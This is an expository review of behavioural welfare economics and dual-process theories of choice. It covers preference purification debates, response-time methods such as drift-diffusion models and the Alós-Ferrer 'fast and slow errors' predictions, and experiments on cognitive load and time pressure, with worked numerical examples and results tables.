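Economists usually judge whether a policy makes someone better off by asking whether she would choose its result. If her choices conflict, they need a reason to rely on some and not others. Cerigioni's method would give them one, because the deliberate choices would reveal her preferences and the automatic ones could be ignored.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), who also built the model of addiction with hot and cold modes, describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may affect the choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. The planner first removes any choices that there is good reason to disregard. Judging by the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another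 if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses each, the planner treats the comparison as ambiguous.

The inferred ranking can depend heavily on which choices the planner removes. Applied to all eight periods of Cerigioni's example, the rule would rank 3 above 2, because the decision maker chose 3 when both were available and never chose 2 when 3 was available, even though she prefers 2. If the planner removes the automatic choices, the rule no longer ranks 2 against 3, and it ranks 1 above 3 without contradiction.

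Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone cannot always show which choices to remove. A person may choose salad for tomorrow's lunch and then cake when lunchtime comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was free from temptation, while others would trust the later one because she properly appreciated the pleasure only then. Bernheim and Rangel would keep both choices and leave open which one to trust. Cerigioni thinks his approach can be less cautious because it rests on a specific account of how people choose.

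### The inner rational agent

Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for the strategy of removing errors to find a person's real preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this strategy treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but nobody offers a psychological account of how the agent inside arrives at its consistent preferences. Their article appeared before Cerigioni's, but his deliberate self, with its fixed ranking of every option, closely fits their description of the inner agent.

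They consider the reply that dual-process theory supplies the missing psychology, with System 2 as the agent and System 1 as the shell. Psychologists who distinguish the two systems usually hold that System 1 evolved much earlier. If so, System 1 should be able to produce reasonably coherent action alone, and System 2 may only support it. Kahneman described System 1 as calling on System 2 when it runs into difficulty. None of this implies that System 2 could rank every option consistently by itself.

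Experiments also suggest that deliberate choices depend on context. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. In another, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than after lunch. These were unusual situations, so on Cerigioni's account most people should have been deliberating. He allows for other models of deliberate choice, which would replace the requirement that deliberate choices fit one ranking. But his method identifies automatic choices by looking for violations of that requirement, so it would find fewer of them if the requirement were looser.

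Infante and colleagues also question whether perfect reasoning would remove the inconsistency. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. These facts may not settle which is better overall, because there may be no correct way to weigh health against pleasure. If there is no correct way, he could take whichever food is displayed more prominently without making an error in reasoning. And if he chose a ranking arbitrarily, the cafeteria could learn nothing from it about what Joe wants.

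### Replies

Hausman replied that one can sometimes identify what Joe really wants without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues answered that Joe's regret may also depend on context. He regrets eating the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. An economist would need some further standard to decide which regret shows what Joe really wants.

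Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave up the idea of true preferences and kept the framework. He thinks that people weigh the aspects of their experience only when they have to choose, and may weigh them differently on different occasions. An economist should therefore disregard a choice only if the person misunderstood the options. In his example, Norma takes a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the red box. If her well-informed choices still conflict, so that she values an object at $3 in one setting and $5 in another, the economist concludes that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

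Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, accepts part of this in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. He grants that no inner agent is needed to leave conflicting choices unresolved, and that correcting Norma's mistake about the boxes may be unobjectionable. But he objects to a harder case, an experiment by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi. People valued the same investment described in two ways, by the amount it would eventually pay and by its rate of return. If someone gave two different valuations and did not understand compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation based on the stated payment as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that an ordinary person may not reason about future payments at all.

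Bernheim's argument seems stronger. An investment of $100 at 7% a year for 30 years pays about $761, but someone who ignores compounding will expect $310. She is mistaken about how much money she will get, much as Norma was about the fruit. Sugden's objection holds only for people who form no expectation of the payment. Asking investors what they expect would help show how many such people there are.

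In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) accepts the objection to most purification but defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach. In her view, a person's interests consist of desires about features of the options, such as wanting food to be healthy, cheap and tasty. A choice can be a mistake if it serves these desires badly. If the desires don't determine which option is best, the comparison should remain open. Sugden answers that the desires may depend on context as much as the choices do.

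Bernheim's test and Cerigioni's sorting exclude different choices. Norma may have thought carefully before taking the yellow box, in which case her choice was deliberate but based on a false belief. Bernheim also mentions people who adopt a rule such as "always choose apples over pears" to avoid having to think. Someone who follows that rule chooses automatically but gets what she wants. Even a perfect record of which choices were automatic would therefore not show which were mistakes.

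Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest use of methods like these. When an unconscious patient's earlier answers conflict, the doctor deciding for them may have to turn those answers into a consistent ranking to use a model. The researchers think this is reasonable as long as nobody claims that the patient had this ranking all along.

Sugden would rather not rank options on people's behalf. By the criterion in his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, people are better off whenever they gain options without losing any. Adding cake to a salad-only menu would then benefit the shopper, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's model it makes her worse off if the cake tempts her.

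## What response times reveal

Response times might distinguish a shopper who buys the same cake every week out of habit from one who loves it, which Cerigioni's method cannot do. The reasoning is that someone who takes the cake within a second is probably acting on habit or impulse, and someone who takes it after ten seconds has probably thought about it. The data are also easy to collect, because laboratory software and online shops can record the time of every click.

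A quick choice isn't necessarily habitual. If System 1 is fast, habitual choices should take little time, but other things also make people quick. Psychologists use the term "reverse inference" for concluding that a choice was habitual because it was quick.

### Quick answers on a teaching website

Rubinstein (2007), in *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, used a website on which teachers set their students problems in game theory. The site timed every answer without telling the students. He added answers from audiences at his public lectures, which gave him thousands of responses to some problems. He classed choices as cognitive (involving reasoning), instinctive, or "reasonless" (made more or less at random).

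In one game, the player chooses between a row that pays either 2 or nothing and a row that pays either 1 or nothing, depending on what an opponent does. The opponent loses whatever the player wins. Of 2,029 students, 63% chose the row with the 2, and their median time was 37 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for the others. Rubinstein argues that the larger prize attracts people instinctively, while choosing the other row takes the extra thought that the opponent will try to avoid losing 2.

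In some games Rubinstein could say beforehand which choice was instinctive, but often he could not. When lecture audiences proposed how to share $100 with a stranger who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, those who proposed an equal split took a median of 43 seconds, and those who offered less took 52 to 56 seconds. Rubinstein concluded that an equal split is the instinctive offer for many people. Because he classified the offer as instinctive from the response times, the same times could not test that classification.

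In his version of the Allais paradox, people who chose a sure $3,000 answered faster than those who chose an 80% chance of $4,000 (20 seconds against 32), and he called the sure prize instinctive. People who chose a 25% chance of $3,000 also answered faster than those who chose a 20% chance of $4,000 (36 seconds against 50). A 25% chance has no obvious instinctive appeal, and he suggested that many people had chosen without much reasoning. With both explanations available, it is hard to imagine a fast choice that would not fit one of them.

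Rubinstein admitted that he had classified the choices intuitively and offered the distinction only as a suggestive explanation. He also thought the method needed samples of several thousand, because people read and think at different speeds. But a large sample doesn't remove a systematic difference between people. If careful readers are slower and also like long odds, choosing long odds will look like the result of deliberation. Rubinstein (2013) later suggested in *Response time and decision making* that sorting people into slow and fast responders may sometimes be more useful than the standard typologies.

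David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak drew the best-known inference of this kind in 2012, from a public-goods game. Each of four strangers received 40 units of money and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each unit contributed cost the giver half a unit and gave half a unit to each of the other three. People who decided faster contributed more. The researchers took this to suggest that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness calculated, and then tested the idea by putting people under time pressure.

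### Ale and bourbon

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that a difference in speed between two kinds of choice may show only which option people liked better. People take longest when two options are almost equally attractive, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Anyone who compares the speed of two kinds of choice therefore has to know how close the options were in attractiveness.

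In their example, an experimenter offers people a series of pairs, each an ale and a bourbon, to find out which drink they intuitively favour. Suppose a drinker takes one second to choose when one drink is much better and three seconds when it is slightly better. The experimenter happens to include six pairs with a much better ale, two with a slightly better ale and two with a slightly better bourbon. The drinker's eight ale choices take 1.5 seconds on average and the two bourbon choices take three seconds, so ale looks intuitive. A colleague who stocks fine bourbons and cheap ales will find the reverse with the same drinker. The result depends on which pairs the experimenter offers, and no set of pairs is neutral unless it makes both drinks equally attractive to each person.

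Krajbich and colleagues showed the same effect in real data. In a dictator game, 25 people each made 70 choices between a more selfish and a more generous way of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds on average and generous ones 3,100. Someone looking only at these times might conclude that selfishness is intuitive, the opposite of what Rand and his colleagues concluded.

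However, these people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so there were more easy selfish choices than easy generous ones. The more often a person chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones (a correlation of 0.6), and people who chose each option about half the time showed almost no gap. The researchers then used each person's choices to estimate how much they valued the other person's money, and from this how strongly they preferred one option in each trial. When the strength of preference was equal, selfish and generous choices took the same time.

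They found the same in choices between $25 now and up to $54 later, the kind of choice that two-self models are most often meant to explain. The 41 participants took the immediate money 53% of the time, with no reliable difference in speed between taking it and waiting. When the researchers kept only the 140 of 216 questions in which the immediate money was attractive, people took it 68% of the time. Those choices looked impulsive because they were faster, at 1,152 milliseconds against 1,257 for waiting. This gap also disappeared once the researchers allowed for strength of preference.

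To show that an experimenter can produce either result on purpose, they repeated the public-goods game with 175 students in Zurich and varied how much each contributed unit paid every group member. If cooperation were intuitive, people who decided faster should have given more at every payoff level.

| Return to each member per unit given | Average share given | Given by faster half | Given by slower half | Correlation between time and giving |
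|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% | −0.15 |

Quick decisions were selfish when giving cost a lot and helped others little, and generous when giving cost almost nothing. At the original rate of return, shown in the middle row, the correlation is too small to distinguish from zero. People in the original experiment gave slightly more than half their money, so on this account their generous decisions would be faster.

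Krajbich and colleagues make a strong case against inferring intuition directly from speed, but their result is weaker evidence that only one process was at work. They inferred strength of preference from choices, so if an impulse influenced those choices, the estimate already includes its influence. An impulse towards immediate money would then look like a strong preference for it, and controlling for strength of preference would remove most of the difference in speed that the impulse had caused. The result rules out an extra speed advantage for one kind of choice at a given strength of preference, but it doesn't show what produced that preference.

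### The psychologists' reply

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, accept that calling a response intuitive because it was fast is a mistake. Dual-process theorists had already named this mistake the labelling fallacy, and Evans and Stanovich had denied that speed defines either type of process. Pennycook and colleagues object that the critique of this inference applies to one kind of dual-process theory but is written as if it applied to all of them.

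They defend a different use of response times, in which researchers compare versions of a problem with and without a conflict, as in De Neys's marble game, and don't label any answer as intuitive or deliberate. De Neys and Tamara Glumicic described a person who sounded like a member of one group but came from a sample made up almost entirely of another, such as 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. Most participants followed the stereotype, but they took about five seconds longer than when the stereotype and the numbers agreed. Participants who followed the numbers were slower too.

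Single-process and dual-process models can both explain that delay. In a single process, conflicting evidence makes the choice closer and therefore slower. In the model Pennycook and colleagues prefer, as in De Neys's revised theory, a conflict between first responses starts deliberation if the person notices it.

They think a further result favours two processes. With less extreme numbers, such as 700 lawyers and 300 engineers, the delay shrank for people who followed the stereotype but did not change for people who followed the numbers. They argue that overriding the stereotype takes the same time however extreme the numbers are, but that some people who follow the stereotype never notice a conflict, and more of them miss it when the numbers are moderate.

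This is a problem for the simplest drift-diffusion model, in which both answers to the same problem take equally long on average, so anything that slows one must slow the other as much. But the explanation depends mostly on some people overlooking the numbers, and a single-process theorist can also assume this. Someone who never takes in the numbers has only one-sided evidence, so the tally reaches its threshold quickly.

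The critique also does not apply to experiments on time pressure, as Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge. In those experiments the researcher decides who has to hurry, so liking an option cannot put someone in the fast group. The results of Krajbich and colleagues also don't rule out a general leaning towards generosity, though they note that a single process can have such a leaning too.

### Errors, fast and slow

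A better test would start from a prediction of which response should be slow. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and several co-authors have built models that derive such predictions from how two processes combine. In the basic version, either a deliberative or an automatic process, selected at random, determines each choice. The automatic process is faster and more consistent, meaning that it produces its most likely response more often than the deliberative process produces its own.

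Suppose half of a shopper's choices between salad and cake come from deliberation, which takes three seconds and leads to salad 70% of the time. The other half come from impulse, which takes one second and leads to the option it favours 90% of the time. On some days impulse favours cake and conflicts with deliberation. On others the shop has put the salad on display, and impulse favours salad too. Choosing cake counts as an error in both cases, because deliberation favours salad.

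| | Share of salad | Average time for salad | Share of cake | Average time for cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes conflict | 40% | 2.75 s | 60% | 1.5 s |
| Processes agree | 80% | 1.88 s | 20% | 2.5 s |

The model predicts fast errors when the two processes conflict, because most errors then come from the automatic process, and slow errors when they agree, because the automatic process then rarely errs and most errors come from deliberation. It also predicts that correct choices will be rarer and slower under conflict. The directions of these effects do not depend on the particular numbers, as long as the automatic process is faster and more consistent than deliberation.

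Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer (2014), in *Fast or Rational?*, tested the predictions on people who had to revise their beliefs after seeing new evidence. The automatic process was the tendency to repeat a choice that had just won and abandon one that had just lost. This tendency sometimes led to the same choice as Bayes' rule and sometimes to a different one. Errors were faster than correct answers when the two conflicted and slower when they agreed, as predicted.

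Other results support the predictions only in part. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer, 2016) found that response times on variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test fitted the predictions, but results for other biases were mixed. *Errors, fast and slow* (Ludwig, Ahrens and Achtziger, 2020) found fast errors under conflict in probability judgements, but not slow errors under agreement.

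The largest test is *Errors, Fast and Slow* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2024), a working paper that became a 2026 article in *Cognitive Psychology*. It reanalysed data from 2,792 participants in 31 experimental tasks, none of which was designed to test the model. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. When the word "blue" appears in red, the automatic process of reading the word conflicts with deliberation. Of 124 statistical tests of the four predictions, 104 were significant at the 1% level.

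The predictions about errors did somewhat worse than the rest. Errors under conflict were not significantly faster in four tasks, and errors under agreement were not significantly slower in five. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani show that the prediction of fast errors also requires assuming that deliberation doesn't take much longer to reach the answer it usually rejects. The evidence comes mainly from attention, memory and similar tasks, and only four tasks involved decision-making. In the one closest to economic choice, 27 people chose repeatedly between symbols with varying payoffs, and errors under conflict were not reliably faster. The model therefore has broad support in perception and reaction tasks, but there is little evidence yet that it applies to economic choice.

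Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suggest that their predictions can test whether two processes are at work. They argue that single-process models can fit fast or slow errors after the fact but cannot predict which will occur. That is true of a model whose settings vary at random from trial to trial, but not of one whose settings follow a known cue. Suppose that a single tally has a drift of 0.5 towards salad and thresholds 1 unit away on either side, and that it starts 0.3 nearer whichever food the display favours. When the display favours cake, she picks salad 58% of the time, and takes 0.70 units of time on average to choose cake and 1.09 to choose salad. When it favours salad, she picks salad 84% of the time and the two average times are swapped, so all four predictions hold.

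So the pattern is good evidence that a cue pulls people towards an answer before they have weighed the rest of the evidence, but it cannot show whether the cue sets off a separate process or gives a single one a head start. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani acknowledge that if both processes are drift-diffusion processes, as Alós-Ferrer assumed in a 2018 version of the model, the resulting model is equivalent to a single process whose drift switches at random between two values. These point towards different foods under conflict and towards the same food under agreement.

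Adele Diederich and Jennifer Trueblood's 2018 model of risky choice is closer still to a single process. An intuitive process drives the tally at first, and a deliberative one takes over at a random moment. People who answer before the switch follow intuition alone. In slower answers, deliberation continues from the tally that intuition has built up, whereas in Alós-Ferrer's version it starts from scratch. Diederich and Trueblood used their model to explain biases in risky choices and did not examine the relative speed of errors, so the evidence above isn't enough to choose between the two models.

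Researchers have begun to combine such models with the idea, defended by Enke and Graeber, that noisy judgement causes many apparent biases. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, assume that people sometimes maximise value imprecisely and sometimes follow a simpler shortcut. They derive new predictions from this mixture and report that two experiments confirmed them. In their account, noise and shortcuts both cause errors, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

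### Preferences from choices and times

Response times can also help with the older problem of finding out what someone prefers. Suppose a shopper takes cake on 60% of visits and fruit on 40%. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that inferring she likes cake better, as most economists would, requires an assumption about noise, meaning how her tastes vary between visits. Without one, her choice frequencies give no information about which she prefers on average. For example, she might prefer cake by 1 unit on the days she takes it and fruit by 4 units on the other days, in which case she prefers fruit by 1 unit on average.

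Such an imbalance is easy to produce. In their example, people choose between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies between occasions. They take the sure payment 60% of the time. But the gamble is never worse by more than 0.83 units of utility and is sometimes better by as much as 2.31, so its average utility is slightly higher. An analyst who assumed symmetrical noise would wrongly conclude that people prefer the sure payment on average.

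Response times help because strong preferences make quick choices. If the shopper's 40% of fruit choices reflected much stronger preferences, she would make them quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a criterion. Let p be the share of visits on which she takes cake, and let F(t) be the share of choices of a given food that she has made within t seconds. She prefers cake, or at least likes it as much as fruit, if

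(1 − p) × F(t) for fruit ≤ p × F(t) for cake, for every t

The criterion requires cake choices to be at least as common as fruit choices within any time limit the economist picks. Suppose that the chooser takes cake within two seconds on 30% of all visits and fruit within two seconds on 10%, and that cake stays ahead at every other limit. Since a time limit corresponds to a minimum strength of preference, preferences for cake above any given strength are at least as common as equally strong preferences for fruit. Her average preference therefore cannot favour fruit. The proof assumes that response time falls as preference grows, but the economist need not know how quickly. In the gambling example, the fastest choices are all of the gamble but the sure payment is chosen more often overall, so neither option meets the criterion, and using it avoids the analyst's mistake.

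With stronger assumptions, response times can reveal preferences between options that economists have never seen a person choose between. If noise is symmetrical, a person who chooses salad over cake slowly and salad over a biscuit quickly must prefer cake to the biscuit, because cake was closer to salad in value. Times vary from one choice to the next, so the comparison needs a single measure of speed for each pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the right measure is the percentile (1 − p)/p of the times for salad, where p is the share of salad choices in that pair. This is the 25th percentile if she takes salad over cake 80% of the time, and the 33rd if she takes salad over the biscuit 75% of the time. Comparing means or medians can give the wrong answer. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, choices and times from the two pairs are enough to calculate how often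 she would choose cake over the biscuit.

Their criterion gives only a ranking, but economists often want to know how much better one option is. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, score each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average score by the average time. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals the drift divided by the threshold. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, the two shoppers who took salad 88% of the time both have an average score of 0.76. Their mean times are 0.76 and 3.05, so their ratios are 1 and 0.25.

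Echenique and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and $10 later. They fitted the model to 100 of each person's choices and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, lower than when they fitted the same model without response times. Including response times also produced larger discount factors, so people looked more patient than their choices alone had suggested. Much of the case for a tempted second self rests on estimates of impatience, which may depend on whether economists use response times.

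If a shopper becomes more cautious when more money is at stake, her threshold rises, she takes longer to choose, and her ratio falls. The economist may then mistake her caution for a weak preference.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* applies a similar idea to groups. This 2026 study pooled 13,793 choices by 98 people from the same experiment and ignored who had made each one. An estimate that used response times came closer to the group's average preference than one that used only choices.

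Response times can also rank people who all make the same choice. Konovalov and Krajbich give the example of Anne and Bob, who both prefer $40 in two weeks to $25 today. Anne decides in five seconds and Bob in ten, so Anne is probably more patient. In data on risk, delay and sharing money, rankings based on response times to questions that nearly everyone answered alike agreed with rankings based on all of people's choices. People were also more likely to reverse a slow choice when asked the same question again. Response times could even show people's preferences without any record of their choices. If raising the later payment makes one person decide faster and another slower, the first must have been leaning towards waiting and the second towards the immediate money.

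Konovalov and Krajbich add that the comparison could mislead if Anne follows a rule of thumb while Bob deliberates. The same problem can arise within one person. The shopper in the earlier example of conflict takes cake on 60% of visits, usually quickly, because she often acts on impulse. If the impulse is faster at every time limit, her choices meet the criterion of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, and the economist concludes that she prefers cake, although deliberation favours salad. The economist could not detect the mistake from her choices between these two foods or their timing, because a single fluctuating preference could have produced the same data.

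## What happens under mental load, time pressure and fatigue

Response times are hard to interpret partly because people also choose quickly when they like an option a lot. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to choose while remembering a string of digits, under a tight deadline or after a tiring task. In a dual-system model, anything that hampers System 2 should move choices towards whatever System 1 favours. If people choose cake over salad more often while holding seven digits in memory, System 1 presumably favours cake, and they usually choose salad because System 2 overrules it.

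This reasoning assumes that remembering the digits weakens System 2 without altering System 1 or making the participant careless, so the experiments test those assumptions as much as they test the theory.

### Cake, salad and seven digits

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) told 165 students that they were taking part in a study of memory. Each student memorised a number in one room and walked to another room to recall it. On the way they passed a cart with a slice of chocolate cake and a fruit salad, each marked $1, and took a ticket for the one they wanted. Of the students remembering two digits, 41% chose the cake, compared with 63% of those remembering seven. When the cart held only photographs of the snacks, the figures were 45% and 42%.

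The students also rated the snacks and described their thoughts. The real cake tempted both groups about equally (4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale), so the digits didn't make it more attractive. But students remembering seven digits reported fewer thoughts about the choice (2.3 on average, against 3.5) and said that feelings had influenced them more. Photographs of the cake tempted people less than the cake itself, which would explain why the digits made no difference when students saw only photographs.

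In a second experiment, 69 students chose between the real snacks and then rated how impulsive they were. Among the more impulsive half, the share taking cake rose from 40% with two digits to 84% with seven. Among the others, it was 37% with two digits and 38% with seven. Students who had just taken the cake might have rated themselves as more impulsive for that reason, so Shiv and Fedorikhin had a separate group rate themselves twice, four weeks apart, the second time after choosing a snack. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.79, so the choice probably had little influence on them.

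The results fit the two-system account closely, but the groups were small. In the first experiment, about 41 students saw the real cake while remembering seven digits, and a result of 63% in a group that size is compatible with a true share from 48% to 76%. *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making* (Deck and Jahedi, 2015) later found no evidence that load made people choose unhealthy snacks more often.

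The effect may also depend on who is eating. *Don't Mind If I Do* (2000) reports that restrained eaters, who normally limit what they eat, ate more high-calorie food under a heavy load than under a light one, while unrestrained eaters ate less. Weaker self-control under load would explain the first result but not the second. Unrestrained eaters may have eaten less because a demanding task distracted them from food. If load has both effects, the average result for a group depends on how many of its members are restrained eaters.

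Even when load leads people to take the cake, they may not regret it. Shiv and Fedorikhin mention a follow-up in which students under load said right after choosing whether they wanted to change their minds. About 90% of those who took cake did not, and the share was similar among those who took salad.

### Risk and patience

Two-self models predict that mental load will make people more cautious about small gambles and less willing to wait for money. Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012) tested this in *Who is “Behavioral”?* with 37 pupils at a Chilean high school. Each pupil answered half of the main sections while remembering seven digits. The load data that Fudenberg and Levine tried to fit came from the same project.

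When pupils chose between a gamble with a narrow range of prizes and one with a wide range, load made them an estimated 33 percentage points less likely to always pick the gamble with the higher average payoff. When the cautious option was a sure payment, the estimated drop was 10 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Load had no detectable effect on patience or on sharing money with another pupil. It also didn't consistently lower scores on a mathematics quiz, which surely needed deliberation, so the researchers warned that their experiment could easily have missed real effects.

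To encourage deliberation, the researchers also had 20 pupils write down a reason for each choice between money now and money in a week. The pupils took the larger payment in an average of 5.05 of six questions, up from 4.25 when they answered the same questions earlier. The larger payment was the later one in all but one question. The increase is sizeable, but answering the questions a second time may have contributed to it.

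Deck and Jahedi reviewed the earlier experiments and ran two larger ones. In the first, about 112 participants at the University of Arkansas remembered either one digit or eight while they did arithmetic and chose between gambles and between payments at different dates. *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making* (Ball, Katz and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication of the first experiment at Virginia Tech with 198 participants, using the original software and a preregistered analysis plan.

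| | Arkansas, 1 digit | Arkansas, 8 digits | Virginia Tech, 1 digit | Virginia Tech, 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied correctly | 72% | 56% | 74% | 59% |
| Took the gamble, when it was over gains | 60% | 53% | 61% | 57% |
| Took the gamble, when it was over losses | 46% | 44% | 45% | 48% |
| Took the earlier payment, when it was due today | 36% | 32% | 37% | 34% |
| Took the earlier payment, when both were in the future | 30% | 26% | 29% | 29% |

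Load made people worse at arithmetic both in Arkansas and at Virginia Tech. In Arkansas, it also reduced the share of gambles people took by 5.4 percentage points, which fits the two-self models, but it made people slightly more patient, contrary to those models. Deck and Jahedi attribute the increase in patience to the payments being hypothetical, and in their second experiment load made people less patient about money. At Virginia Tech, load had no reliable effect on either risk-taking or patience.

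Deck and Jahedi attributed much of their result to the people whose arithmetic suffered most. Load cut gambling by 7.1 points in that half of the sample and by 3.5 points in the other. This 3.6-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Ball and colleagues divided their sample in the same way, and also by working memory and Cognitive Reflection Test score, and found no link between any of these and the effect of load on risk-taking.

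Other experiments do not resolve the matter. In Blaywais and Rosenboim (2019), *The effect of cognitive load on economic decisions*, people who bid for lottery tickets took more risk under load. Dominiak and Duersch (2024) found that load altered choices between gambles with known odds but not attitudes to gambles with unknown odds, and that people still preferred more money to less. Results for generosity are also mixed. Kessler and Meier (2014) found a large effect of load on charitable giving, then failed to reproduce it with the same procedure and participant pool. They suspected that the study's place in a session of unrelated experiments had affected the results.

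### Do different loads have the same effect?

If digits, sounds and deadlines all weaken the same System 2, they should all change choices in the same way. Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017), in *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, gave the same people four kinds of load. In three conditions, participants remembered an eight-digit number, remembered a pattern of dots, or listened to a string of letters and pressed a button whenever a letter matched the one three places earlier. In the fourth, they had nothing to remember but only three seconds to choose, instead of the usual 21.

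The digits and the letters had similar effects. People did worse at mathematics and logic puzzles and took fewer gambles, but divided money with others as before. The dots had a modest effect on choices in the same direction, and the deadline had a larger one. The people most affected by one load tended to be most affected by another, which Deck and colleagues took as compelling evidence for two systems. They published a revised version as *On the consistency of cognitive load* (Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta, 2021).

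The agreement suggests that the loads draw on a common resource. It is weaker evidence that the resource belongs to a second system, because a single process with limited capacity would also perform worse under every load, especially in people with the least capacity to spare. The deadline also made people careless. They got more questions wrong that had obvious answers, such as multiplying by zero, or choosing between a sure sum and a gamble whose worst outcome paid $2 more than the sure sum.

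### Checking that the load worked

When load has no effect on choices, a dual-system theorist can say that the digits were too easy to remember. Alós-Ferrer, Ritschel and Achtziger (2022) offer a way to check this in *Cognitive Load in Economic Decisions*. They use the model described in the previous section, in which either a fast automatic process or a slow deliberative one determines each choice, and assume that load makes the automatic process take over more often. People under load should then choose faster on average, whatever they choose.

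The same model shows why their choices may not change. Suppose that impulse decides half of a shopper's choices and leads to cake 90% of the time, while deliberation decides the other half and leads to salad 60% of the time. She takes cake 65% of the time. Under load, impulse decides 70% of her choices, and deliberation becomes less reliable, leading to salad only 55% of the time. If impulse works as before, she takes cake 77% of the time. But if load also makes impulse less reliable, so that it leads to cake only 74% of the time, she takes cake about 65% of the time, as she did without load. If impulse takes one second and deliberation three, her average time still falls from 2 seconds to 1.6 under load.

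Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the effect of mental load in seven experiments with 628 people. In three of them, participants managed firms and chose how much to produce. The deliberate rule was to work out the most profitable amount, given what rivals had last produced, and the automatic rule was to copy whichever firm had just earned the most. In the first of these three, people who had to remember seven digits took 9.4 seconds per decision, compared with 13.2 seconds for those who didn't. When the two rules recommended different amounts, people imitated 37% of the time under load and 35% without it, a difference that could be chance. The second experiment found a small but significant rise in imitation, from 32% to 35%, and the third found none. Effects on voting and probability judgements were also mixed or absent, although people chose faster under load in all seven experiments.

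The researchers concluded that load had shifted people towards the automatic process in every case. But someone trying to remember a number for a reward has a reason to answer before she forgets it. In a drift-diffusion model, she would lower her threshold, and a single process would then produce faster and more random choices. Faster answers therefore show that the load changed how people decided, which helps to interpret a null result, but not that a second process took over.

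### Deciding against the clock

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak used deadlines to test whether cooperation is intuitive. In their public-goods game, they told some people to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds. Those who met the deadline contributed 15 percentage points more than those who waited as instructed, which the researchers took as confirmation that cooperation is intuitive.

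The original analysis excluded the many participants who had missed the deadline, which undoes the random assignment. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 would give 70% of their money and 50 would give 30%, however long they had, so the average is 50%. If 27 of the generous people and 7 of the others meet the deadline, those 34 give 62% on average. The deadline then appears to have raised giving by 12 points, although it changed nobody's decision. Generous people could be faster because, for example, they have a stronger preference or grasp the rules more quickly.

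According to Medical Xpress (2017), Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen proposed a large replication to settle the question. *Registered replication report* (2017) combined 21 studies, each with its methods and analysis registered in advance. Of the people under time pressure, 66% missed the deadline. The hurried group gave 10.4 points more when the researchers left these people out, as the original study had, but 0.4 points less when they included everyone. Including everyone in the original study's analysis reduced its difference from 15.3 points to 8.6. According to the replication's summary, selection explains the difference between the two analyses.

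Keeping everyone in the analysis weakens the test of time pressure, because most people missed the deadline. About 34% of the hurried group decided within ten seconds, compared with 7.5% of those told to wait, so the instruction changed the speed of only about 27% of people. If it affected giving only by hurrying these people, its estimated average effect on them was about −1.4 points (−0.37 divided by 0.27). That is still close to zero, but the estimate is nearly four times as uncertain as the original −0.37.

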